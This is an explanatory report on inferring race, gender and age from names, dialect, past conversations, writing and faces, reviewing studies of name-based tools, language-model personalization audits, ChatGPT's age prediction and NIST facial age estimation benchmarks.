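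Children are the hardest case for a rule based on requests. Yan and colleagues point out that age-appropriate films can protect a child, and a child is unlikely to ask for them. An adult who mentions playground games, perhaps a parent or a teacher, loses little by getting a few family films. A child who gets films for adults may lose more, so a fairly uncertain guess can be worth acting on. Guessing is harder to justify when recommending a neighbourhood or a career, because a wrong guess can do considerable harm and the user has no obvious way to notice it.

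In many of the other cases, the model doesn't need to guess a group. Someone who likes miso soup can get recipes for Japanese food whether or not they are Asian, and a man who designs clothes can get advice about fabrics. The interest is better evidence of what the user wants than the race or gender it suggests. Where identity does matter, as with some health risks, a chatbot can ask the user, unlike a face classifier or a captioning model.

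## Race and gender guessed from names, dialect and past conversations

Hobbies and food are weak evidence of who someone is, but a name looks much stronger. Researchers, companies and governments use names to guess people's gender and race when their records include neither. Chatbots often have access to a user's name, dialect and earlier conversations.

### How a name becomes a label

Most name-based tools start from a list of people whose gender is on record, such as US baby names, and calculate what share of the people with each name are women. *Name-based demographic inference and the unequal distribution of misrecognition* (Lockhart, King and Munsch, 2023) gives the example of Leslie. If 77 per cent of the Leslies on the list are women, the tool gives every new Leslie a 77 per cent chance of being a woman. Many users then pick the likelier gender and label every Leslie a woman, which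 is wrong for 23 per cent of them.

The probability that someone named Leslie is a woman also depends on the group the person belongs to. Women make up 83 per cent of the American Sociological Association's section on sex and gender, but only 33 per cent of its section on mathematical sociology. If women were half of the people on the original list, Bayes' rule gives about a 94 per cent chance that a Leslie in the first section is a woman, and 62 per cent in the second. A tool that uses only the name gives 77 per cent for both. Country matters too, since Andrea is usually a woman's name in the United States and a man's in Italy.

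Lockhart and colleagues compared the tools' guesses with how 19,924 social science authors described themselves. Genderize.io, the most popular gender tool, was wrong for 4.6 per cent of them, but it mislabelled women 3.5 times as often as men. Given the size of each group, it mislabelled about 2 per cent of the men and 6 or 7 per cent of the women. Among Chinese authors, it mislabelled 13 per cent of the men and 43 per cent of the women. These rates exclude people for whom the tool returned no result.

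Chinese names lose information when they are written in the Latin alphabet, so more data would not fix most of the errors on them. Two Mandarin names, one masculine and one feminine, both become "Zhang Wei" in an English database. Language models can't recover the lost information. In *Who Gets Counted?*, Pipal, Wack and Vogel (2026) gave 10,000 Chinese given names in Latin letters to Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial model, and it left 92 per cent of them without a gender label. On the 735 names that both Haiku and Genderize.io labelled, each matched the name's majority gender 85.4 per cent of the time.

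Like the commercial face services, Genderize.io was wrong about every non-binary author. It was also wrong about 57 per cent of transgender authors, but 92 per cent of those it misgendered were also non-binary. Its error rate for trans men was 8 per cent, compared with roughly 30 per cent for the commercial face services on Instagram portraits. The difference may be because a trans man can choose a name that signals his gender. However, the survey had fewer than 100 transgender people in this comparison.

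### Race from a surname and an address

Tools that guess race count in the same way, usually with surnames from the US census. The best of the four in the survey by Lockhart and colleagues mislabelled 14 per cent of authors overall. It was wrong for under 10 per cent of White and Chinese authors, but for 55 to 80 per cent of Black, Filipino, and Middle Eastern or North African authors. The scoring was generous, because a guess counted as right if any of the tool's labels matched any of the person's own.

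Tools that guess race from surnames often mislabel Black Americans, partly because slavery left many Black and White families with the same names. If 60 per cent of people with a surname are White and 35 per cent are Black, such a tool labels all of them White. Pipal and colleagues tested this on North Carolina voters, who state their own race when they register. Using surnames alone, a census-based tool called WRU labelled 82.0 per cent of Black voters as White and only 16.7 per cent correctly. When it also used the neighbourhood from each voter's address, it labelled 62.8 per cent correctly. The address helps because many neighbourhoods are mostly Black or mostly White, but it is also a stereotypical cue, and it makes Black voters in mostly White neighbourhoods harder to identify.

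Adding first names means relying on another skewed dataset. According to *Avoiding bias when inferring race using name-based approaches*, one source of first names by race is mortgage applications, which overrepresent White people and underrepresent Black and Hispanic people.

Marriage makes guesses of race from surnames less accurate, mainly for women. *Gendered Misclassification from Surname-Based Race Imputation* (2026) reports that a tool for guessing race from names and location was right for 64.8 per cent of Asian men but 55.2 per cent of Asian women, and for 85.8 per cent of Hispanic men but 79.0 per cent of Hispanic women. Many women take a partner's surname, which may point to the partner's group. If marriages between groups cause the error, a woman's earlier surname should not improve the guess when her partner belongs to her own group, and it did not. The gap was small among White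 voters, and the tool was slightly more accurate for Black women than for Black men.

Errors also vary within a group, which makes them hard to correct. Lockhart and colleagues found that parents' education affected the error rate for Black and Indian scholars in opposite directions. Their paper is inconsistent about which group's error rate rose with parents' education, but in either case, applying the same adjustment for education to both groups would make the errors worse for one of them.

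### How often models recognise a Black user

Language models learn from text which names are associated with which groups, rather than consulting a list. *Tracing the Latent Threads* found a unit inside Llama 3.1 whose closest words are Chinese surnames such as Huang and Wang. This unit is among those most closely aligned with the model's internal direction for "Asian".

Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, tested whether different cues to the same group have the same effect. They wrote 14,440 requests for advice about health, salaries and the law, such as whether to see a doctor about unexplained weight loss. The right answer never depended on the user's race or gender. They then added one of four kinds of cue:

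- an explicit statement, such as a memory note that the user is a Black male
- a first name, such as Tyrone, in a memory note
- a real earlier conversation by someone who had reported their race and gender
- a translation of the request into African American Vernacular English, a dialect that many Black Americans speak

The combinations came to 14.8 million prompts, which the researchers gave to LLaMA-3.1 8B, OLMo-2 7B and the much stronger GPT-5.2. Separately, they asked each model to guess from the same kinds of prompt whether the user was Black, White or unknown. The table shows how often the models answered "Black" when the cue pointed to a Black user. The ranges cover three lists of names and two collections of conversations.

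| Cue | LLaMA-3.1 | OLMo-2 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit statement | 99.4% | 65.1% | 99.3% |
| Dialect | 14.5% | 0% | 9.7% |
| First name | 4.7–11.2% | 0% | 8.6–35.6% |
| Earlier conversation | 0.1–1.7% | 0% | 0.2% |

Some of these figures are low because the models showed good judgement. The earlier conversations were about things like managing email or finding a desk for a small apartment, which gave very little evidence of anyone's race. Names also vary in how strongly they suggest race, and "unknown" is the better answer for a user called Naomi. GPT-5.2 answered "Black" for 35.6 per cent of prompts with names from a list that includes Jamarcus and Lakendra, and for 8.6 per cent with names from a list that includes Naomi, Natasha and Jackson.

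First names are the weakest name cue. When Pipal and colleagues gave Haiku the full names of voters, it assigned a race to 53.8 per cent of them, but only to 28.8 per cent when it had just surnames and 9.9 per cent when it had just first names. In *Demographic Inference from Social Media Data with Multimodal Foundation Models* (2025), GPT models that saw only the names of 263 X users got gender right for 94 per cent and race or ethnicity for 69 per cent.

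### What a White default does to error rates

Without any cue, LLaMA-3.1 and OLMo-2 answered "White" almost every time. GPT-5.2 mostly answered "unknown", although all three models were instructed to guess even when the signal was weak.

Suppose a service has 1,000 users, 850 of them White and 150 Black. A model that always answers "White" is right for 85 per cent of them but wrong for every Black user. LLaMA-3.1 did only slightly better with the names it recognised most easily. It answered "White" for 98.2 per cent of prompts with White names and "Black" for 11.2 per cent of prompts with Black names. The table applies those rates to the 1,000 users.

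| Model | White users given a wrong label | Black users given a wrong label | Black users given the right label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "White" | 0 of 850 | 150 of 150 | 0 |
| LLaMA-3.1, clearest names | 15 of 850 | 133 of 150 | 17 |
| Always "unknown" | 0 of 850 | 0 of 150 | 0 |

LLaMA-3.1's overall accuracy is 85.2 per cent, almost the same as without looking at the names. The 15 errors for White users may include a few "unknown" answers. A model that always answers "unknown" and one that always answers "White" both recognise no Black users, but the first gives nobody a wrong label. The share of Black users a model recognises is therefore a poor measure of harm unless we also know what it answered for the rest. GPT-5.2 recognised 9.7 per cent of Black users from dialect, compared with 14.5 per cent for LLaMA-3.1, but it may well have mislabelled far fewer.

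Haiku left 75 per cent of the Black voters in the North Carolina data unlabelled and labelled 67.2 per cent of the rest correctly. Out of 1,000 Black voters, it would label 168 correctly and 82 wrongly, while WRU, using surnames alone, would label 167 correctly and about 830 wrongly.

Haiku's caution looks much better for the voters themselves, but it introduces new errors for a researcher who counts only the labelled voters. Black voters made up 25 per cent of the sample, but only 9.7 per cent according to Haiku's labels. The Black voters for whom it answered "Unknown" were also older than average, at 55.0 years compared with 50.1. White voters were 4.3 years older than Black voters on average, but Haiku's labels made the gap about 10.3 years. Leaving out the voters it had not labelled accounted for 4.4 of the 6 extra years.

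Haiku also labelled fewer voters when given their county, although that made the guess easier. Labels are therefore missing partly because the model avoids identifying people and partly because it is uncertain about their names. Conventional tools also leave people unlabelled when users accept only high-confidence answers. *Performance of name-to-gender inference* found that this reduces wrong labels but excludes a disproportionate number of people from Asian countries.

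### How the cue mattered more than the group

Tonneau and colleagues then measured how each cue changed the model's advice. For each request, they subtracted the model's average answer without the cue from its average answer with it. If two cues raise and lower the answers to the same requests by similar amounts, the correlation between these changes is close to 1.

| Comparison | Average correlation |
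|---|---|
| Black and White users, same kind of cue | 0.98 |
| Same race, names from different lists | 0.99 |
| Same race, names and explicit statements | 0.84 |
| Same race, dialect and any other cue | 0.49 |
| Same race, all pairs of different kinds of cue | 0.66 |

A Black user's name changed the answers in nearly the same way as a White user's name, but in a rather different way from a Black user's dialect. This is partly because the cues also change the prompt in ways unrelated to race. Both names appear in a memory note, which may affect the answer whatever the name is, and an earlier conversation makes the prompt several times longer. Every change is also measured against the same set of answers given without a cue, so random variation in those answers raises all the correlations.

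A correlation of 0.98 doesn't rule out unequal treatment, because a constant difference, such as $1,000 less for Black users in every job, wouldn't lower it. Tonneau and colleagues therefore also compared average outcomes for Black and White users. Most differences were small, and the largest were about 8 per cent. But which group was favoured depended on the cue. In eight of the nine combinations of model and task, at least one cue favoured Black users while another favoured White users, by more than chance would explain. Gender cues showed the same pattern in eight of the nine combinations.

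An audit that used only one cue would have disagreed with the majority of cues about the direction of the difference in 32.4 per cent of cases for race and 22.6 per cent for gender. Names rarely disagreed with the majority, but three of the cues were lists of names, so names had a large influence on what the majority was. Their agreement with it is therefore weak evidence that names show the correct direction.

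### What an audit based on names can miss

Many audits of language models change only the name in a prompt, a method borrowed from studies that send employers identical job applications under different names. The method works less well if the model seldom associates the name with a group. Suppose a model recommends $1,000 less to users it infers are Black, and it makes that inference for 11 per cent of users with Black names and 2 per cent of users with White names. The average difference between the two groups will be only $90, and the auditors may conclude that the model treats them alike.

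Some evidence suggests that a model's answers follow its guess about the user more closely than the cue. In salary advice, GPT-5.2 recommended $1,239 more for users it guessed were Black than for those it guessed were White, while a cue that the user was Black added only $238. However, the $1,239 difference was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero in one of the paper's checks. The researchers also asked for the guess in a separate prompt, so it may not match anything the model inferred while giving advice.

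Lists of names can also make an audit look more reliable than it is. The three lists shared few names but produced almost identical changes in the answers. A researcher who repeated an audit with a new list would get the same result and learn nothing about users whose race or gender the model infers from other cues.

Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026), in *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, tested names, explicit statements and earlier conversations on seven models, collecting more than 10 million answers. They checked 24 combinations of a task and a demographic attribute (age, gender or race) for significant differences between groups. Names in the system prompt (the instructions a model gets before the user's first message) produced differences in one of the 24 combinations, and explicit statements by the user produced differences in 20. Real earlier conversations, which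 the researchers consider the most realistic cue, produced differences in nine. Another cue produced exactly the same differences between groups in only two of those nine. An audit based on names would therefore miss most of the differences that real conversations produce, and an audit based on explicit statements would find many that real conversations don't produce.

The correlations from Tonneau and colleagues are a better guide to whether one cue can substitute for another than the higher ones from Weeber and colleagues, which range from 0.91 to 0.96. Weeber and colleagues correlated the answers themselves, not the changes from a prompt without a cue. Answers to the same questions will correlate strongly even if the cues have quite different effects, because a software engineer gets a higher salary recommendation than a cashier whatever the user's name is.

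The contrast between names and explicit statements also appears when a model plays a person instead of advising one. Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, found that models wrote less stereotyped self-descriptions when playing "Ms. Garcia" than when playing "a Hispanic woman". They recommend using names in such prompts. But the models may have recognised the group less often from a name, and the researchers used ten names for each group, which by itself would make the descriptions more varied.

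### When dialect changes the advice

A model can treat someone differently without naming their group. In a 2024 study of dialect prejudice, Hofmann and colleagues found that language models judged speakers of African American English more harshly than speakers of standard English, even when the text didn't mention race.

OLMo-2 never guessed that a user who wrote in the dialect was Black, yet the dialect changed its advice more than it changed the other two models' advice. Compared with standard English, the dialect raised the rate of favourable answers by 4 per cent in one kind of advice and 8 per cent in another, and lowered the recommended salaries by 8 per cent. A check of whether the model can identify Black users would have missed this effect, and removing its guess about race would not have helped.

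The model may be responding to the form of the sentences. The translated requests scored as easier to read than the originals, and reading level predicted the answers in all nine combinations of model and task. Whether the model reacted to race or to grammar makes little difference to a Black user who gets a lower salary recommendation, but it affects the remedy. If the cause is grammar, a developer would have to make the advice depend less on how people write, which would also help White users who speak the dialect but not Black users who don't.

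The translations are a weak point of the experiment. GPT-5 nano produced them under instructions to translate literally, and one native speaker checked all 546 building blocks and corrected two. The translated requests include "I done had unexplained weight loss for two days", and some replace Chicago with "Chi-Town". One reviewer's approval is good evidence that the sentences are possible, but not that people write to a chatbot about their health this way. The study also had no White dialect for comparison, so it can't distinguish a reaction to this dialect from a reaction to any non-standard English.

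### Topics that stand in for groups

Earlier conversations affected the models' advice even though the models hardly ever recognised the user's race from them. The topics of those conversations may explain some of the differences Weeber and colleagues found between groups, because they used only five conversations for each group and didn't match their content.

Neplenbroek and colleagues examined this in the study of real conversations in which Kimi K2.6 had struggled to guess who the users were. Where salary recommendations differed significantly between groups, the two most distant groups were about $360 apart on average. Recommendations based on individual conversations could differ by up to $20,000. The recommended salary rose when users talked about luxury travel and fell when they talked about budgets. The most distant groups got different answers to at most 2.5 of 50 yes-or-no questions.

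The researchers found a link between younger users and job searches, and a similar one for gender. Women and non-binary users talked about gender and LGBTQ+ identity more often than men did. Models gave more liberal answers to political questions after these conversations, so women and non-binary users received more liberal answers on average.

Topic explains only part of the pattern, however. When the researchers added topics to their statistical analysis, the measured influence of demographic groups fell by about 14 per cent. That influence was small to begin with, and what remained may come from writing style, finer differences in subject, or some inference about the user. Telling the models not to base advice on the user's characteristics helped only with political questions.

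### What else a name carries

Names that suggest race usually suggest other things too. In the experiment by Tonneau and colleagues, the Black names include Hattie, Mamie and Roosevelt, which sound like names from an older generation, and Mamadou and Fatou, which are common in West Africa. The White names include Yitzchok and Rivky, which suggest Orthodox Jewish families, and Aoife and Niamh, which are Irish. Names also signal social class, a problem researchers have long recognised in studies of job applications. If a model recommends a lower salary to Hattie than to Brynley, it may be responding to age, class or race, and researchers could find out which only by comparing names matched on the other two.

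The racial categories are also American. The four-cue experiment covered only Black and White users in the United States, and its gender results come from the same users. Lockhart and colleagues point out that "African American" cannot represent how people in Africa are classified by race. A tool built on American records will still assign American labels to names from anywhere. Rethnicity, a tool trained on US voter records, was right for 73.7 per cent of the North Carolina voters but only 55.8 per cent of a sample of political science authors from many countries. That sample deliberately included a large share of hard cases.

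Tests that use names almost entirely miss non-binary people. Weeber and colleagues had to represent them with names that men and women share, and found no significant differences in the models' answers. When users said they were non-binary, the models judged who was at fault in everyday disputes less accurately than they did for men, in some cases by 5 percentage points or more.

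## Age guessed from writing, behaviour and faces

The way someone writes can suggest their age as well as their race. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (Lee, October 2026) describes a test in which six language models had to match three short texts to their writers, a 17-year-old boy, a 28-year-old woman and a 45-year-old man. The texts were handwritten answers to an extra-credit question on a community-college biology exam. The question asked what happiness is and whether the student was happy.

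### Three answers about happiness

The 17-year-old wrote that happiness has "numerous interpretations depending on the person" and that he was content with life but unsure if he was happy. The woman said she was happy and listed what she had, including a roof over her head, a full belly and a car. The 45-year-old wanted season tickets for an ice hockey team.

Each model had to match the answers to the three writers' ages and genders and say how confident it was. Lee ran 1,081 sessions in July 2026, varying the order of the answers and what the prompt said about them. The table shows the results when the prompt gave no background. Random guessing would, on average, match a third of the answers correctly and attribute the 17-year-old's answer to an adult two-thirds of the time.

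| Model | Sessions | Answers matched correctly | Average stated confidence | 17-year-old's answer given to an adult |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 36 | 94% | 67% | 8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 17 | 76% | 87% | 29% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 40 | 63% | 64% | 50% |
| Grok 4.5 | 42 | 35% | 73% | 81% |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 42 | 25% | 86% | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 42 | 23% | 88% | 90% |

The three weakest models usually attributed the 17-year-old's answer to the 28-year-old woman, so they got his gender wrong as well as his age. Across all the matching prompts, Gemini, Grok and GPT-4o tended to be more confident when they were wrong. Only Claude tended to be more confident when it was right, and the link was weak.

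After most sessions, Lee revealed the correct labels and asked the model to explain its choices. DeepSeek used "stereotype" or a related word in 68 of 114 explanations, far more than any other model. In some, it acknowledged that it had treated enthusiasm for sport and a grammatical slip as signs of adolescence. Yet DeepSeek was the least accurate and most confident model in the table. Each session started afresh, so it could not learn from its explanations. Even so, a model's fluent explanation of a bias after it has seen the answer is poor evidence that it will avoid that bias next time.

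### What one formal teenager can show

Older people often write more formally, so a model that treats formality as a sign of age will usually be right. It makes mistakes only with writers who don't fit the stereotype, such as a teenager who writes formally for a teacher.

Adding a sentence about how writers adapt to their audience raised GPT-5.6's accuracy from 63 to 84 per cent, but had no detectable effect on the three weakest models. Saying that the answers came from a community-college exam lowered Claude's accuracy from 94 to 69 per cent, perhaps because "college" suggests adults. The same statement also led GPT-5.6 to refuse to guess in 12 sessions.

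Formality may not have caused the errors. The models could use each label only once, so a model that labelled the hockey fan a teenager had to attribute the formal answer to an adult, regardless of its style. DeepSeek's explanations suggest that this happened at least sometimes.

Lee also asked the models for ages without offering any labels, which removes this constraint. The best model, Gemini, got the 17-year-old's age right in 33 per cent of sessions, and the three weakest never did. A single estimated age counted as right only if it was within three years of 17, so an estimate of 21 would have counted as an error. But 21 is a reasonable guess about an unknown writer, and nothing in the prompt indicated that any writer was a minor.

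The study includes only one 17-year-old. Showing a model the same texts 42 times shows how consistently it misreads them but not how it would do with other teenagers, and Lee warns against treating the figures as general error rates. No people took the test for comparison, and outsiders can't check the ages because the signed originals are missing. The study is good evidence that recent models can make this mistake with high confidence, but it provides almost no information about how often they do.

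### Younger women and older men in web data

Web data also link age with gender. *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models* (Guilbeault, Delecourt and Srinivasa Desikan, Nature, 2025) examined nearly 1.4 million images and videos from Google, Wikipedia, IMDb, Flickr and YouTube. Women appeared younger than men across occupations and social roles, and the gap was largest in occupations with high status and pay. Nine language models trained on web text had the same association between women and youth.

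US census data show no systematic age difference between working men and women, so the statistic here is wrong for the workforce. In the kitchen example, by contrast, the model exaggerated a true statistic.

ChatGPT made the same assumption in job applications. When the researchers had it write résumés, it described women as younger and less experienced than men, and when it evaluated résumés, it rated older men more highly. The invented applicants had no true age to get wrong, but a model that made the same assumption about real applicants would tend to underestimate women's age and experience.

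### How ChatGPT predicts a user's age

Since January 2026, OpenAI has used a model to predict whether a ChatGPT account belongs to someone under 18. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), the signals include how long the account has existed, the times of day the user is active, patterns of use over time and the user's stated age. OpenAI's help page *Age prediction in ChatGPT* also lists general topics of conversation. The prediction can override a stated date of birth and can change later. When the system has too little information or confidence, it defaults to the more restricted version of ChatGPT.

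OpenAI doesn't say how much weight it gives each signal. Some are stereotypical cues, so the system might mistake a teacher preparing algebra worksheets or an adult student with a new account for a teenager. Topics alone are probably weak evidence, given how poorly Kimi K2.6 guessed age from real conversations. OpenAI's system also has the account's history, which may help considerably.

OpenAI moves accounts that the system classifies as under 18 to a version of ChatGPT launched in August 2026. *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (OpenAI, 2026) describes stronger safeguards on subjects such as self-harm, violence and sex, and reminders that discourage students from having ChatGPT do their homework. An adult misclassified as a minor keeps the account but gets the same restrictions.

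OpenAI notifies users when it moves them to the teen version because of a new age prediction. Adults can then prove their age through Persona, an outside company, which asks for a live selfie, a government ID or both, depending on the country. Persona deletes the selfie and ID within seven days and gives OpenAI only a date of birth or an age prediction. Once a user has proved their age, OpenAI stops predicting it.

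If Persona uses only a selfie, it checks one age guess with another, so a 20-year-old who looks 16 could fail both and need ID. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reports that some adults were put in teen mode and worried that getting out would invade their privacy. Biometric Update criticises OpenAI for calling the process "fast" and "simple" without plainly saying that it is biometric.

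Appeals also correct only the errors that put adults in teen mode. A 15-year-old who gave a false birth date and passes for an adult has no reason to appeal, so that error may last until the system changes its prediction.

### The 12 per cent figure

OpenAI's announcements and help page give no error rate for ChatGPT's age-prediction system. The best-known figure comes from the Wall Street Journal, which reported that the system had classified about 12 per cent of minors as adults, according to The Decoder and Sherwood News in March 2026. The Decoder estimated that about 100 million under-18s use ChatGPT each week. At that error rate, the system would misclassify about 12 million of them. The figure was reported during a dispute over a planned "adult mode" with erotic content, which OpenAI then postponed. The rate may have changed since, because OpenAI says it keeps refining the model.

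The figure is hard to judge without knowing what share of adults the system mistakes for minors, because a system can miss fewer minors by restricting more adults. Suppose 100 of 1,000 users are minors, and the system catches 88 of them but wrongly restricts only 5 per cent of the 900 adults, or 45 people. About a third of the accounts in teen mode would then belong to adults.

Identifying a user as a minor also helps only if the teen version protects them. Fowler (2026), in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*, describes tests by Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit. Its testers set up accounts linked to a parent and talked about self-harm or hiding an eating disorder, in some cases for an hour, without triggering an alert to the parent. Some other safeguards worked.

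### Estimating age from a face

A facial age estimator returns a number, which a website can compare with a cut-off. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests these estimators on photographs of people whose ages are on record. *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation* (Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues, 2024) used about 11 million pictures from visa applications, immigration offices, border crossings and arrests. It reported the *mean absolute error*, which is the average gap between estimated and actual age in either direction. On one set of visa photographs, the lowest error fell from 4.3 years in 2014 to 3.1 years in 2024.

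Because of these errors, websites usually set the cut-off well above the legal age. For a legal age of 18, a common cut-off is 25, and anyone with a lower estimate has to prove their age in another way. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining facial age estimation*, summarises how errors varied among the six algorithms in NIST's first report:

- **Sex:** The mean absolute error was higher for women than for men with every algorithm, photo collection and age band.
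- **Age:** One algorithm put 20-year-olds at 25 or over about fifteen times as often as it did 14-year-olds.
- **Region of birth:** One algorithm put 6 per cent of 17-year-old men born in Eastern Europe at 25 or over, and 84 per cent of those born in West Africa.

The mean absolute error ignores direction, so the result for women doesn't show that the software underestimates their ages. The West African result does show a direction, because that algorithm would let most of these 17-year-olds through. Young adults from Eastern Europe would probably face more unnecessary checks. Which group is worse off depends on whether the concern is children getting in or adults having to show ID.

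NIST (2026) groups people by region of birth because it is often a strong indicator of ethnicity. But someone born in Nigeria and a Black American born in Ohio fall into different groups, so the West African figure may not apply to Black Americans.

Newer algorithms do better for some groups. Biometric Update's *ROC impresses in NIST biometric age estimation benchmark, Shufti makes debut* reports that an algorithm in NIST's February 2026 results had a mean error of 2.5 years for South Asian women, the lowest so far. Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* reports that, in the May results, the company Innovatrics had reduced its error for East African men and women to under 3.5 years. Another company, Dermalog, had the lowest rate of underage people passing a cut-off of 25, at 1.7 per cent, plus or minus 1 percentage point.

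NIST updated its age estimation results again on 29 July 2026, and there is still no single best algorithm. Singal (2026) reports in *NIST age estimation results show why the best algorithm depends on the use case* that rankings change with demographics, image resolution and the cut-off. A company that buys the top-ranked algorithm overall may therefore get a poor estimator for its own users.

Estimates also vary between pictures of the same person. NIST tested the first six algorithms on self-portraits that the artist Noah Kalina had taken almost daily for a decade. Even the most stable algorithm's estimates had a standard deviation of more than two years from day to day, and all six overestimated his age by about five years. If a website allows repeated attempts, a 17-year-old may therefore get several chances at an estimate high enough to pass.

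### What happens when the cut-off rises

Suppose an algorithm's estimates for people of the same age follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 4 years. The mean absolute error is then about 3.2 years, close to NIST's best result on the visa photographs in 2024. In group A, the estimates are right on average. In group B, they are 2 years too low. The chance that someone passes is

chance of passing = 1 − Φ((cut-off − true age − bias) / 4)

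where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve below z, and the bias is 0 for group A and −2 for group B. For a 17-year-old in group A and a cut-off of 25, z is (25 − 17) / 4 = 2, so the chance of passing is about 2 per cent. The table compares 17-year-olds who wrongly pass with 24-year-olds whom the website wrongly blocks until they prove their age.

| Cut-off | 17-year-olds who pass, group A | 17-year-olds who pass, group B | 24-year-olds blocked, group A | 24-year-olds blocked, group B |
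|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 40% | 23% | 7% | 16% |
| 21 | 16% | 7% | 23% | 40% |
| 25 | 2% | 1% | 60% | 77% |

A higher cut-off lets fewer minors through but blocks more young adults, and every cut-off wrongly blocks more adults in group B than in the other group. If the groups are the same size, group B makes up about 70 per cent of the blocked 24-year-olds at a cut-off of 18 and 56 per cent at a cut-off of 25. Its share falls only because the higher cut-off blocks most 24-year-olds in both groups.

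Giving group B its own cut-off of 23 would make the two groups' error rates equal. But the website would then have to ask or guess which group each visitor belongs to, and if it guessed wrong, it would apply the wrong cut-off. Correcting the estimator's two-year bias avoids this problem.

NIST found the same trade-off in real photographs. For one company's algorithm, raising the cut-off from 25 to 31 reduced the share of minors who passed from 2.9 to 0.3 per cent, but increased the share of adults wrongly challenged from 8.2 to 19.9 per cent. A website with nine adult visitors for every minor would wrongly challenge about 40 more adults for each additional minor it stopped.

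### Guesses, documents and stated birth dates

One argument for guessing users' ages is that a child can type a false birth date when asked for one, although this simpler method reveals little about adults. Ofcom, the British regulator, has therefore ruled that self-declaration is not a highly effective check under the Online Safety Act, but accepts that facial age estimation and photo ID can be highly effective.

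Identity documents are much more accurate about age, but they usually also reveal a person's name, and some adults don't have any. A face estimate doesn't have to identify anyone, and the website doesn't need to keep the picture. In 2024, Biometric Update's *NIST finds biometric age estimation effective in first benchmark, coming soon* reported that, with suitable cut-offs, face estimates could be as effective as checking the birth date on an ID. But those cut-offs work partly by sending many young adults to another check, so the privacy benefit goes mainly to people who look well over 25.

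Most users don't have to do anything when a service predicts age from behaviour, but the service has to analyse how both adults and children use it. A ChatGPT user who objects can write to OpenAI or, if the option is available, verify their age by giving Persona a selfie or an ID, so avoiding the analysis may mean accepting another intrusion on their privacy.

Guessing age is harder still when the legal limit is lower. Ofcom says current methods separate adults from under-18s fairly well, but that far fewer methods can tell a 14-year-old from a 16-year-old. Adding the usual seven-year margin to a limit of 16 would send everyone who looks under 23 to another check, including many 16-year-olds, who are old enough but may have no ID.

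As with gender words in captions, the right threshold depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. If exposing a minor to harmful material is nine times as bad as wrongly restricting an adult, a service should restrict any account with more than a 10 per cent chance of belonging to a minor. That would restrict many adults, which is easier to justify if they lose little and can correct the mistake quickly, but adults who look young and have no accepted ID may be unable to correct it.
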